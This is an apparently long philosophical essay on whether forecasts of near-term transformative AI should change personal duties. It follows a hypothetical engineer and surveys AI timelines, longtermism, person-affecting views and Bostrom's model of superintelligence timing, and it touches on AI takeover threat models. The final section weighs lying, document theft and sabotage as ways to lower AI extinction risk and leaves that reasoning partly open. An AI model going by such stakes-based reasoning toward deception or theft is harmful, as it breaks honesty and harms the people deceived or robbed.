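# Ethical action during rapid AI development: whether a person's moral commitments should change when transformative technology is near

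## What could the nearness of transformative AI change in a person's duties?

Some people believe that artificial intelligence will transform the world within years, and they wonder whether this changes what they owe their parents, children, employers, strangers and people not yet born. Philosophers have long debated most parts of this question, such as how to weigh results against rules and how to act under uncertainty, but predictions of such large changes within such a short time are newer.

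Suppose a software engineer who maintains scheduling systems for hospitals is offered a job across the country at a frontier AI company, one of the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Her father is 79, lives alone and has started having falls. Last year she promised him that she would move back to his town next spring. But she believes that AI will probably transform the world within five years, and she thinks she could make that change a little safer in the new job. If she didn't believe this, she would turn the offer down without much thought. Should the belief change her decision?

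Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a person's probability distribution over when it will arrive, so the engineer's "five years" is only one point on hers. The blogger Scott Alexander gives three points on his timeline for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He estimates a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

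A moral commitment is a rule, role, promise or trait that a person means to keep even when tempted to drop it in a particular case. The engineer has several, including the promise, her role as a daughter and a habit of telling the truth. They would be worth little if she reconsidered them every time an attractive alternative came up.

Moral philosophers would analyze her case differently depending on their school. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected results, so they care about the promise only because of the consequences of breaking it, such as her father's disappointment, perhaps his broken hip, and other people trusting her less.

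Deontology, usually associated with Immanuel Kant, holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results, at least within limits. On this view, the promise binds her because she made it, and a somewhat better outcome elsewhere doesn't release her from it. Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and holds that right action is what a person of good character would do. A virtue ethicist would consider closely how she decides, including whether she talks to her father before she signs and whether she is honest with herself about the salary.

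"Expected results" here means expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose the engineer scores moving home at 10, whatever AI does. She scores the job at 50 if transformative AI arrives within five years, because then she has few other chances to help, and at 2 if it doesn't. At a probability of one half, the job's expected value is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 2 = 26, well above the 10 for moving home. She has invented these numbers, as people do in most arguments of this kind. Consequentialists think this calculation, done properly, always settles what to do, but deontologists and virtue ethicists can also use it where no duty or trait settles the matter.

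### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that "AI is about to change everything, so morality has to change too" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them without noticing.

The most modest reading is that the same principles require new acts because the facts have changed, just as a doctor's duty to treat a patient can require a different treatment once test results come back. Suppose the engineer's principle is to look after her father for as long as he needs it. If she expects an ordinary decade, that might mean taking a dull, well-paid job and saving for a nursing home in 2034. If she expects the world to be unrecognisable by 2031, the savings matter less and this year's visits matter more. Her duty to do useful work might meanwhile favour working at the AI company. The nearness of transformative AI can therefore give her reasons to be at home as well as reasons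 to be away, and this is compatible with every moral theory.

Facts about AI affect a person's duties only if she can do something about them. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar lists four features of a field where people should work out the ethics before the technology arrives: progress is fast, the gap between discovery and society-wide use could be small, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and there are ways to influence them. Lazar has researchers in mind, but the ability to influence outcomes matters just as much for a private person. A programmer with an offer from a frontier AI company may have that ability, while her father, who reads the same news, mostly doesn't.

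A bolder reading is that extreme stakes create exceptions to a principle. On this reading, the engineer still thinks that everyone, including her, should keep their promises, but she thinks this promise has to give way, as a lunch appointment would if she had to help at a car crash. A forecast alone isn't enough to show that. A great deal must be at stake, and breaking this particular promise must make a difference to it. Even when the stakes for the world are enormous, her choice may matter very little, for instance if the company would hire someone just as good the following week. If she does go, she still owes her father an explanation and an apology, and probably a paid carer, none of which would make sense if the promise had simply lapsed.

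The boldest reading is that the principles themselves need replacing. Lazar gives a reason to take this seriously. He defines transformative AI a little differently from the definition above, as AI that causes rapid, radical change in nearly every sector and has capabilities that are hard to anticipate in detail. He thinks such AI will probably alter human capacities radically, create non-human agents that plausibly count as moral persons, or both. Yet existing moral and political theories assume that moral persons are roughly equal in their abilities, can hurt one another and need one another. Software agents could also copy themselves, merge and split. If the engineer made a promise to an agent and forty copies of it existed the next day, it's not obvious what she would owe.

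A version of this argument applies to her father's case, but only in a world that already has transformative AI. Part of the reason she owes him care is that he needs it and she can give it. If a machine in 2035 lifts him, cooks for him and keeps him company better than she does, someone could argue that the old duty has lost its basis, and someone else could reply that he wanted his daughter. She has to answer the offer now, while he still depends on her. Lazar describes the exercise as writing a "spec sheet" for philosophers to use once they know more. Accepting all of it would not give a person permission to break a promise next spring.

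In practice, people tend to move from a modest claim to a bold one. The engineer starts with a forecast, which by itself could only change what her duties require, and ends up feeling that the old kinds of duty no longer apply.

### How near is it?

All of this leans on nearness, and forecasters disagree about nearness by decades.

Some of the shortest published timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that an AI company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all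 white-collar work.

The researcher forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the group now forecasts what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The actual probability of the forecast event is therefore lower, because governments or companies might intervene.

The group also revises its forecasts quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" (an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to program) from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts are the earliest in the group, gave the superhuman researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

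Then METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic, the frontier company that makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues read this as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even with its most aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. Forecasters are being honest when they revise their estimates this much on new evidence, but the engineer shouldn't base a promise on any single month's estimate.

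The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Institute surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. It asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability at 80%. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave 2050 as the year, with a 25% chance by 2039, and superforecasters said 2047.

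Most of the gap looks like real disagreement about AI rather than a difference in definitions. The AI Futures Project's expert-beating AI is if anything more demanding in skill than the panel's AGI, since it has to outdo the top experts and not just the 90th percentile. The panel's extra conditions on price, public sale and majority agreement might add some years, and so might the chance of a slowdown, but they seem unlikely to add twenty. The panel also answered half a year before METR's study, and some members have presumably changed their forecasts since.

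AI may have large effects even if AGI arrives late. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans. So although most of the panel doesn't expect AGI until mid-century, the experts on average see about a one-in-three chance that AI's impact will at least match agriculture's by 2040.

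Recent forecasting records somewhat favour the shorter timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters were the most over-cautious, AI experts were less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

By contrast, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) looks at real work inside AI companies. He estimates that AI there reaches 80% success only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google, or 16 minutes at OpenAI after he adjusts for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmarks are more than thirty times longer.

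Some people also doubt METR's study. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) reports that sceptics complain of Anthropic's heavy redactions, and that the company's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. Ball works for Anthropic's rival OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, according to a passage quoted in Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noahpinion, 2026). Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted the data.

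In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz estimates the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He calls a plan bad if it depends on one arriving that soon or on one not arriving that soon.

### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the short-timeline picture is fundamentally wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, as a very important technology that is still a tool people can and should control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so the large effects will take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. AI could be both normal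 in their sense and transformative. They disagree with the AI Futures Project more about speed and control than about how large AI's effects will eventually be.

They warn that drastic policies that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. A similar warning applies to personal choices. If AI spreads as electricity did, the engineer has time to watch what it does and adjust. Her offer is then like any other from a large firm in an important industry, and it raises the usual questions about whether the firm behaves decently. Breaking her word to a 79-year-old would do near-certain harm for a speculative gain. Little in her ethics would need to change, though she would often have to apply the old duties about fairness and inequality.

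Narayanan still held this view in September 2026, when he responded to an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research AI now carries out. He argued that delegating tasks is different from automating a process, and that automating a process is different from speeding up progress. His precedent is programming, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and where the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects humans to remain the bottleneck, doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He acknowledges, however, that human control could break down if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people at enough points to oversee it.

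Critics mostly dispute the claim that AI will spread slowly. Lazar replies that every sector already depends on computer systems from companies that build or finance frontier AI, so an over-the-air update can give billions of people a new model. He expects some uses to lag and others to arrive almost overnight. Alexander concedes more, agreeing that diffusion is very hard. He gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them. He also gives a 25% chance of such AI by 2027, so the chance of both is about 6% if the two are independent, which they probably aren't. Even if capable AI arrives early, society may not be transformed soon afterward.

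The AI Futures Project's choice of milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, suggests a better reply. Only the company that trained such a system has to adopt it, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms wouldn't hold it up. The question is then whether people remain a bottleneck inside the AI companies themselves. METR's estimate is evidence that they are becoming less of one at Anthropic, but Naam's figures are evidence that they are still a bottleneck at Google and OpenAI.

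The engineer still has to put some probability into her calculation. On her invented scores, the job beats moving home if the chance of transformative AI within five years is above one in six, so what she should do depends on which forecast she trusts. If she trusts Lifland and colleagues, and expects such AI to change society quickly, she would put the chance well above one in six. If she trusts the panel, she would probably put it below, since 80% times 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and the chance by 2031 must be smaller.

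But if she scores the job at 1,000 instead of 50, the threshold drops below 1%. Few forecasters would give a probability that low, so her timeline hardly matters any more, and her decision depends on how she arrived at the 1,000. Such a score often comes from counting vast numbers of people who are not yet alive, as longtermists do when they treat improving the long-run future as a key moral priority.

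## How much do future and distant beings count against those near to us?

The engineer can score the new job at 1,000 only if she counts a great many people besides her father. Philosophers debated how much people who are far away count before they paid much attention to people in the far future, and they reuse many of the same arguments.

Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) when millions of refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter. He imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that he should wade in, even though it would muddy his clothes. Singer explains this with the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to. Because the principle makes no exception for distance, Singer concludes that a refugee thousands of miles away has as strong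 a claim as the child in the pond, and that the money people in rich countries spend on new clothes should go to famine relief. He grants that we can often judge better what someone nearby needs, but he treats this as a practical point about how to help.

Most philosophers who resist his conclusion agree that the refugee's life is worth as much as the child's, but deny that equal worth means equal duties. Robert Goodin, in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), treats special duties as general duties that a society has assigned to particular people, much as a beach assigns swimmers to a lifeguard. Old people do better when each has someone clearly responsible for them than when everyone is vaguely responsible for them all. Samuel Scheffler, in *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), goes further and argues that part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is seeing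 it as a source of reasons that one doesn't have towards strangers. If the engineer helped her father only when he was the neediest person within reach, she would hardly be treating him as her father.

Under both replies, strangers still have serious claims on us, but neither gives a way to weigh those claims against those of people near to us. The engineer should obviously save a drowning child even if it means missing a Sunday phone call. Whether she should break a promise to move home depends on how much good she could do elsewhere, and longtermists think that amount could be astronomically large.

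### The argument from the size of the future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should care more about protecting humanity's future than about speeding up technology. If civilisation could spread to other galaxies, every year of delay in getting there would mean that an enormous number of possible lives were never lived. But galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades, so losing the whole future would be far worse than starting it late. Bostrom calculates that cutting the risk of such a loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

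*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues for a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. It claims that in the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money and which career to choose, the best options are close to the best for the far future, and most of their benefit falls there. The paper defines the far future as everything after roughly the next hundred years.

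This argument works only if a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. If we discounted well-being by just 1% a year, one death today would outweigh about 145 deaths in 500 years' time, and the far future would soon count for almost nothing. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. But almost all moral philosophers reject such discounting, because when someone is born seems as irrelevant to the worth of their life as where they are born.

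The expected number of future lives must also be large. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate is 10¹⁴, or 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which is higher because of small chances of very large futures. If biological humans filled the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶ of them, so even a 0.01% chance of that adds 10³² to the expected number. A 50% chance of humanity dying out tomorrow would only halve the expected total.

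The size of the future matters to the argument only if something we do now reliably affects it. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions the world would stay in for a very long time once it entered them. Extinction is the clearest example. Rule by a superintelligent AI might be another, whether the AI pursued its own goals or those of a dictator who built it. If the world hasn't settled into any such state yet, making a better one slightly more likely could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

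Suppose somebody lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, this is worth 8 billion ÷ 1 million = 8,000 expected lives. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses 10¹⁶ as a conservative number of future lives, which assumes that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and holds a billion people at a time, each living for a century. With that figure, the same reduction in risk is worth 10 billion expected lives, which is more than the number of people alive today.

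Greaves and MacAskill assume that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, so saving 8,000 people from malaria would cost about $32 million. For AI safety, they assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, lowering the risk by one in 100,000. On these assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety saves an expected 100 lives using their most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, and a trillion using their main estimate, compared with 0.025 for $100 spent on bednets.

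If we redo their sum counting only people alive today, the spending saves an expected 80,000 lives (one in 100,000 of 8 billion) at $12,500 each, which makes bednets about three times better. But Greaves and MacAskill also cite a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5%. At 5%, the same spending saves 4 million people now alive at $250 each, and easily beats bednets. The break-even point is a risk of about 0.3%. So an engineer who thinks AI has a several-per-cent chance of killing everyone within her lifetime doesn't need longtermism to consider AI safety important. She does need it if she thinks the risk is tiny, or wants to claim that safety work is millions of times more important than anything else. Both versions of the sum rest on the guess that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard evidence for this guess, and they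 made it when very few people worked on the problem.

The argument is also harder for one person to accept than for a society. On these numbers, a donor who gives $10,000 lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and she might doubt that she should pass up a certain good for that. Greaves and MacAskill consider this worry, which philosophers call fanaticism, one of the most plausible ways for their case to fail. Their main answer is that the alternatives look bad too. Imagine a sequence of gambles that starts with a sure benefit, where each step slightly lowers the chance of winning and enormously increases the prize. Each step looks like an improvement, yet together they lead to a minute chance of a gigantic prize. Anyone who rejects that result must refuse some step, and so must hold that no increase in the prize at that step, however large, would make up for a tiny loss of probability. This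 shows that ignoring small probabilities has an implausible consequence, but not that the engineer must make whatever sacrifice is needed to avoid ignoring them.

### Does this century matter more than others?

Longtermists often add that people alive today have unusual influence over the future. Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that "we live during the hinge of history." He thought that humanity was gaining the power to transform itself and its surroundings, and that if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, it would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* similarly argues that the economic growth that began with the Industrial Revolution created the conditions for the most dangerous epoch in human history, in which the risks people create far exceed the natural ones.

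In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020), MacAskill doubted that ours is the most influential time, meaning the time when a little extra effort on the long-run future does the most good. If humanity lasts a million years, ours is one of 10,000 centuries, and without further evidence it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be the most influential. He added that people have become better able to improve the long-run future as they have learned more. A well-meaning person in 1600 wouldn't have known what to work on, and people in 2300 may think the same of us. That would be a reason to save money and pass it on to later generations.

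Critics reply that we shouldn't treat every century as equally likely to be the most influential, because early generations can destroy or lock in everything that comes later, while late generations can't affect earlier ones. AI strengthens this reply, since it could soon cause such destruction or lock-in. MacAskill (2025) holds in *Better Futures* that persistent path-dependence, in which early choices keep shaping everything after them, is likely to arrive soon. This is compatible with his earlier doubts, because a century can be very influential without being the most influential one ever.

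The engineer has perhaps thirty years of work left, and she needs to know whether the next five are worth much more than the rest. She doesn't have to compare her century with the year 9000 to work that out. The next five years are worth much more if AI settles the important questions by 2031. If that happens in the 2040s, she could look after her father first and take an AI job later, probably with a better idea of which one to take.

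In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad shows that the belief that reducing extinction risk is astronomically valuable is in tension with the belief that the risk is very high, though many people hold both. Suppose every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Adding up the value of all the centuries, each multiplied by the chance that humanity survives through it, gives a total of v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries, even with no limit on how long humanity could last. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while leaving later risks unchanged, raises the expected value of the future by f × v. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would therefore add only one century's worth of value, because the risk returns in the next century.

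With 10 billion lives in each century and a constant 20% risk per century, our one-in-a-million cut is worth 50,000 expected lives instead of 10 billion. At a constant 1% risk, it would be worth a million. So a given cut in this century's risk is worth less to someone who expects the risk to stay high.

Longtermists can avoid this problem by supposing that the danger is temporary. If the risk falls to one in a million per century after the current period, humanity can expect about a million more centuries, which at 10 billion lives per century again gives 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall, such as growing wealth, growing wisdom or settling other planets. People who expect superintelligence have another reason to expect it, because an AI that shared our aims might protect us against nearly everything else. But they must then be right both that AI is very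 dangerous now and that it will later keep the world extremely safe for an extremely long time.

Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* also argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated. One difficulty is that for humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting the full billion years, the average risk per century would have to stay below about two in a million. The engineer could hope to help lower the risk only over the next decade, which would achieve much less than securing those billion years.

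### Surviving and still falling short

Even if the long-run future matters most, preventing extinction may not be the best way to improve it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill distinguishes between surviving, meaning the chance that we avoid losing nearly all the future's value this century, and flourishing, meaning how good the future is if we survive. He measures flourishing against the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

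Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation would on average achieve only 10% of the value of the best feasible future. These figures are close to MacAskill's own. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of that value. Making every surviving future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the average from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

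In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, Bentham's Bulldog argues that a rich, peaceful civilisation could still achieve little, because nearly every past society has done terrible things without noticing, and ours keeps tens of billions of animals in conditions we would call torture if they were human. A civilisation with far more power could make far larger mistakes, and if AI guarded its institutions, it might never correct them.

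The result depends heavily on the 10%. For someone who thinks a world without war, poverty and cruelty would already be 90% as good as the best feasible one, the result reverses, because removing the risk to survival would add 18% and perfecting the survivors' future only 8%. MacAskill argues that a near-best future is a narrow target, which is plausible if value keeps growing with the number and quality of lives, and less plausible if there is a level that is good enough. He also admits that people know less about how to work on flourishing than on survival, so he treats the two as roughly comparable.

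He recommends, among other things, preventing a small group from seizing power, giving AI good and reflective values, and thinking about the rights of digital beings. If he is right, the engineer should ask what the AI company wants her to do. Making the company's models obey whoever controls them could help humanity survive but also make a dictatorship easier.

### People who will never exist

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. This is the core of a person-affecting view, on which one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people. On this view, human extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people who would die, but the trillions who would never be born would lose nothing, because they would never exist. Most people reason this way about their own families.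 A couple who decide against a third child don't think they have wronged anyone, even if the child would have been happy, though they would wrong a child they had and neglected.

This view can give full weight to a girl who will live in 2150 whatever we do. It only denies that creating someone is a benefit large enough to weigh against harm to people who already exist. On this view, the one-in-a-million cut is worth 8,000 expected lives, and an AI safety job is one good job among others.

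Parfit identified a problem for such views. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations they change who exists. If we burn all the coal, most of the people who suffer in 2200 would never have lived had we been more careful. Greaves and MacAskill use climate policy to argue that a view can't be right if it implies we have wronged none of these people. Many defenders of such views therefore adopt a wider version, which compares the people in one outcome with their counterparts in the other, even if they are different individuals.

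Greaves and MacAskill think this wider version restores the case for longtermism about AI. If a badly designed superintelligence or a dictator takes over, there will still be a huge population, and the only difference is how good its lives are. Making those lives better is an improvement even if adding lives isn't. This argument works well for dictatorship, where the population is probably human. It's less convincing if AI takes over and replaces people with software, because the choice then also determines what kind of beings exist and how many. The person-affecting view therefore removes most of the force of the argument against extinction but leaves a good part of the argument against permanent tyranny.

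### A father against trillions of strangers

Bernard Williams objected to the whole method of adding people up and then asking whether we may favour our own. In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), he discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A philosopher might justify saving her by saying that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife. Williams replies that this gives the man "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that he would simply think of her.

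Williams argues that people's attachments and projects give them a reason to go on living, and that without these nobody would have a reason to follow impartial morality either. The engineer might show that moving home is compatible with maximising expected value, since carers prevent hip fractures and rested employees work better. Williams would say that if she needs this proof, she has already lost part of what she was trying to justify. But his own example is a rescue in which somebody dies either way, and it doesn't follow that she should always move home, however much others would lose. Williams never claimed that attachments always take priority.

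Partiality can favour future people as well as those alive now. Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018) argues that most of our reasons to care about posterity don't come from beneficence, the duty to do good to others. He builds on an earlier thought experiment in which you learn that everyone will die thirty days after your own natural death. Your own life would be no shorter, but most people would be horrified and see much less point in cancer research, in writing novels, perhaps even in raising children. Much of what we value presupposes that others will carry on. Scheffler concludes that love, interest and our valuing of particular things give us reasons to want humanity to continue. These reasons could move the engineer to work on AI safety, but they don't grow in proportion to the number of future people. A future with 10²⁴ people doesn't give her a billion times more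 reason to care than one with 10¹⁵, and the aim isn't to fill the future with as many people as possible.

Longtermists have an answer to partiality that doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Greaves and MacAskill argue that when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor and no serious moral prohibition applies, one ought to choose something close to the best option. They note that people plausibly lose ordinary freedoms in wartime, such as living with their families. They allow that some acts may always be permitted, such as saving the life of one's child, but they think choosing a career for the sake of the far future usually involves comparatively minor sacrifices.

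This fits many people, for example a graduate choosing between two decent first jobs, but it fits the engineer badly. She promised somebody who depends on her that she would move home, so moving is more than a freedom she would like to keep. She might sacrifice little or even gain, since AI companies pay well, and most of the sacrifice would fall on a 79-year-old. Greaves and MacAskill compare her situation to a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War or a citizen deciding whether to vote, whose duty is real although no particular person gains much from it. In a footnote they concede that none of these examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. The engineer's choice does have that feature, though she would be leaving only one identified person.

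If the engineer accepts the argument, how much must she sacrifice? Andreas Mogensen, in *Moral Demands and the Far Future* (2021), argues that philosophers since Singer have misunderstood how much utilitarianism demands. They assumed that it requires rich people to give until the world's poorest are no longer badly off, which is a heavy demand but one that would end. Once the far future counts, the duty to improve it seems to override even the duty to help people in extreme poverty, including the refugee whom Singer wanted us to treat like the drowning child. There is also no obvious point at which enough has been done. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit to the sacrifices morality can require, hardly anyone in a rich country is near it. Their reply supports giving more money and attention to the future, but it does little to settle how far the engineer may neglect a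 person she has a duty to.

Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and don't settle whether the far future should dominate a much wider range of choices. So a good case for putting the next billion dollars into AI safety doesn't yet show that the engineer should reconsider every choice in her life, or break her word.

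### Should AI come sooner or later?

These views about the future can support opposite conclusions about AI. The usual longtermist case for delay follows *Astronomical Waste* in holding that a few extra years would lose little of the future's value, while an AI catastrophe could destroy all of it. Some effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, object that this treats AI like an asteroid that would leave the planet empty. AIs that displaced humanity could go on to build their own civilisation, spread through the galaxy and perhaps lead excellent lives. An impartial utilitarian shouldn't care whether happy minds are made of carbon or silicon. If so, the objectors say, the case for delay rests on a preference for our own species.

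The objection is awkward for longtermists because their large estimates of future lives often depend on counting digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill count non-biological descendants of comparable moral status as "human", and their estimate for a settled Milky Way rises from 10³⁶ lives to 10⁴⁵ if those lives can be digital. Longtermists who count such minds when estimating the size of the future must also count them when assessing an AI takeover.

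Supporters of delay can, however, say that a takeover would probably produce a worse future. The AIs might not be conscious, or they might not care about anything that makes lives go well. Killing or subjugating humanity would also be some evidence of how an AI treats those in its power. Objectors answer that nobody has shown that AIs would do worse than humans, whose record with other animals is poor. But the longtermist case for delay doesn't require the AI future to be much worse. If an AI civilisation would be 90% as valuable as a human one, the one-in-a-million cut in the risk of takeover would be worth a tenth of 10 billion lives, or one billion. The case fails only if the AI future is expected to be about as good or better, and the decision would then depend on the interests of people alive today.

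Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will die of something. He assumes the average person has about 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

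It may still be better to wait while safety improves. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, waiting is worthwhile, roughly, while the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe is larger than the 2.5% yearly risk of dying without superintelligence. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best wait under his formula is about nine years, with a launch at a risk of about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about eight months, and at 5% there is no reason to wait.

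In later versions of the model, people value nearby years more than distant ones, dislike gambling with their lives, or learn from safety tests. For many of the model's settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most once they can study the actual system.

Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* angered a number of readers. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, counts it as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, and that he sets aside future generations and digital minds. On the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for speed anyway. The reply was that a person-affecting view probably isn't the whole truth,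 but might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament" of competing views.

The 97% figure depends largely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Life expectancy is also an average, so it more than triples even at a 90% risk that everyone dies. Most people would refuse that gamble for themselves and would resent somebody else taking it for them. Scheffler's thought experiment suggests that if people now alive care deeply about humanity continuing, a calculation of what is good for them that counts only their own years of life leaves out something they want. Bostrom's models are still useful against anyone who assumes that delay does no harm. By his figures, about 170,000 people die every day, and some of them might have lived if a safe superintelligence had arrived sooner.

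The engineer's father is among those with the most to lose from a delay. Bostrom expects the old and the sick to prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, although he notes that a grandparent may want to wait for a grandchild's sake. Loyalty to her father could therefore make the engineer hope for faster AI, while concern for future generations makes her want to slow it down.

AI systems may also have claims on the engineer. If they can suffer, they count for the same reason that a refugee or a person in 2150 does, and a company could run millions of them long before anyone settles a galaxy. Bentham's Bulldog warns of digital versions of factory farms. Nobody yet knows whether any AI is conscious, so she would be assuming an answer if she either gave the systems full weight or left them out. A person-affecting view gives them no claim to be created, but it would give them a claim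 to moral consideration once they existed and could be harmed. She might help decide how such systems are treated if she worked at the AI company, but she would have little say in the hospital job.

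## Do very high stakes justify breaking ordinary moral rules?

Suppose the engineer wants the job at the AI company but doubts she will get it unless she claims two years of research experience she doesn't have. She would normally never lie on an application. But if only people alive today count, lowering the risk of human extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, and she thinks she could do at least that much in the job. Kant argued that you mustn't lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and hardly anyone agrees with him. If she may lie to a murderer to save one friend, why shouldn't she lie to a recruiter to save eight strangers?

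The argument for breaking ordinary moral rules gets stronger as the stakes rise. Suppose someone thinks AI will probably kill everyone within ten years, and could lower that risk by one percentage point by stealing a company's documents. The theft would save 80 million lives in expectation. Burglary, blackmail and sabotage all look trivial by comparison.

We also admire some people who seem to have reasoned like this. In 1944, Norwegian saboteurs sank the Hydro, a ferry carrying heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme, and eighteen people died. The ferry's watchman had found the saboteurs on board but let them stay after one of them, Knut Haukelid, told him they were hiding from the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, decided this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand instead. Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but Haukelid couldn't know that, and few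 people blame him. Somebody who expects AI to cause extinction may think she is in Haukelid's position, with the whole world at risk.

The engineer's lie fails even on these terms. If it works, she probably takes the place of someone who really has the experience and would have done more to lower the risk. People who calculate the value of breaking a rule often imagine their plan going well and forget to consider what would happen if they kept the rule. Still, a better plan than hers might do more good than keeping the rule would.

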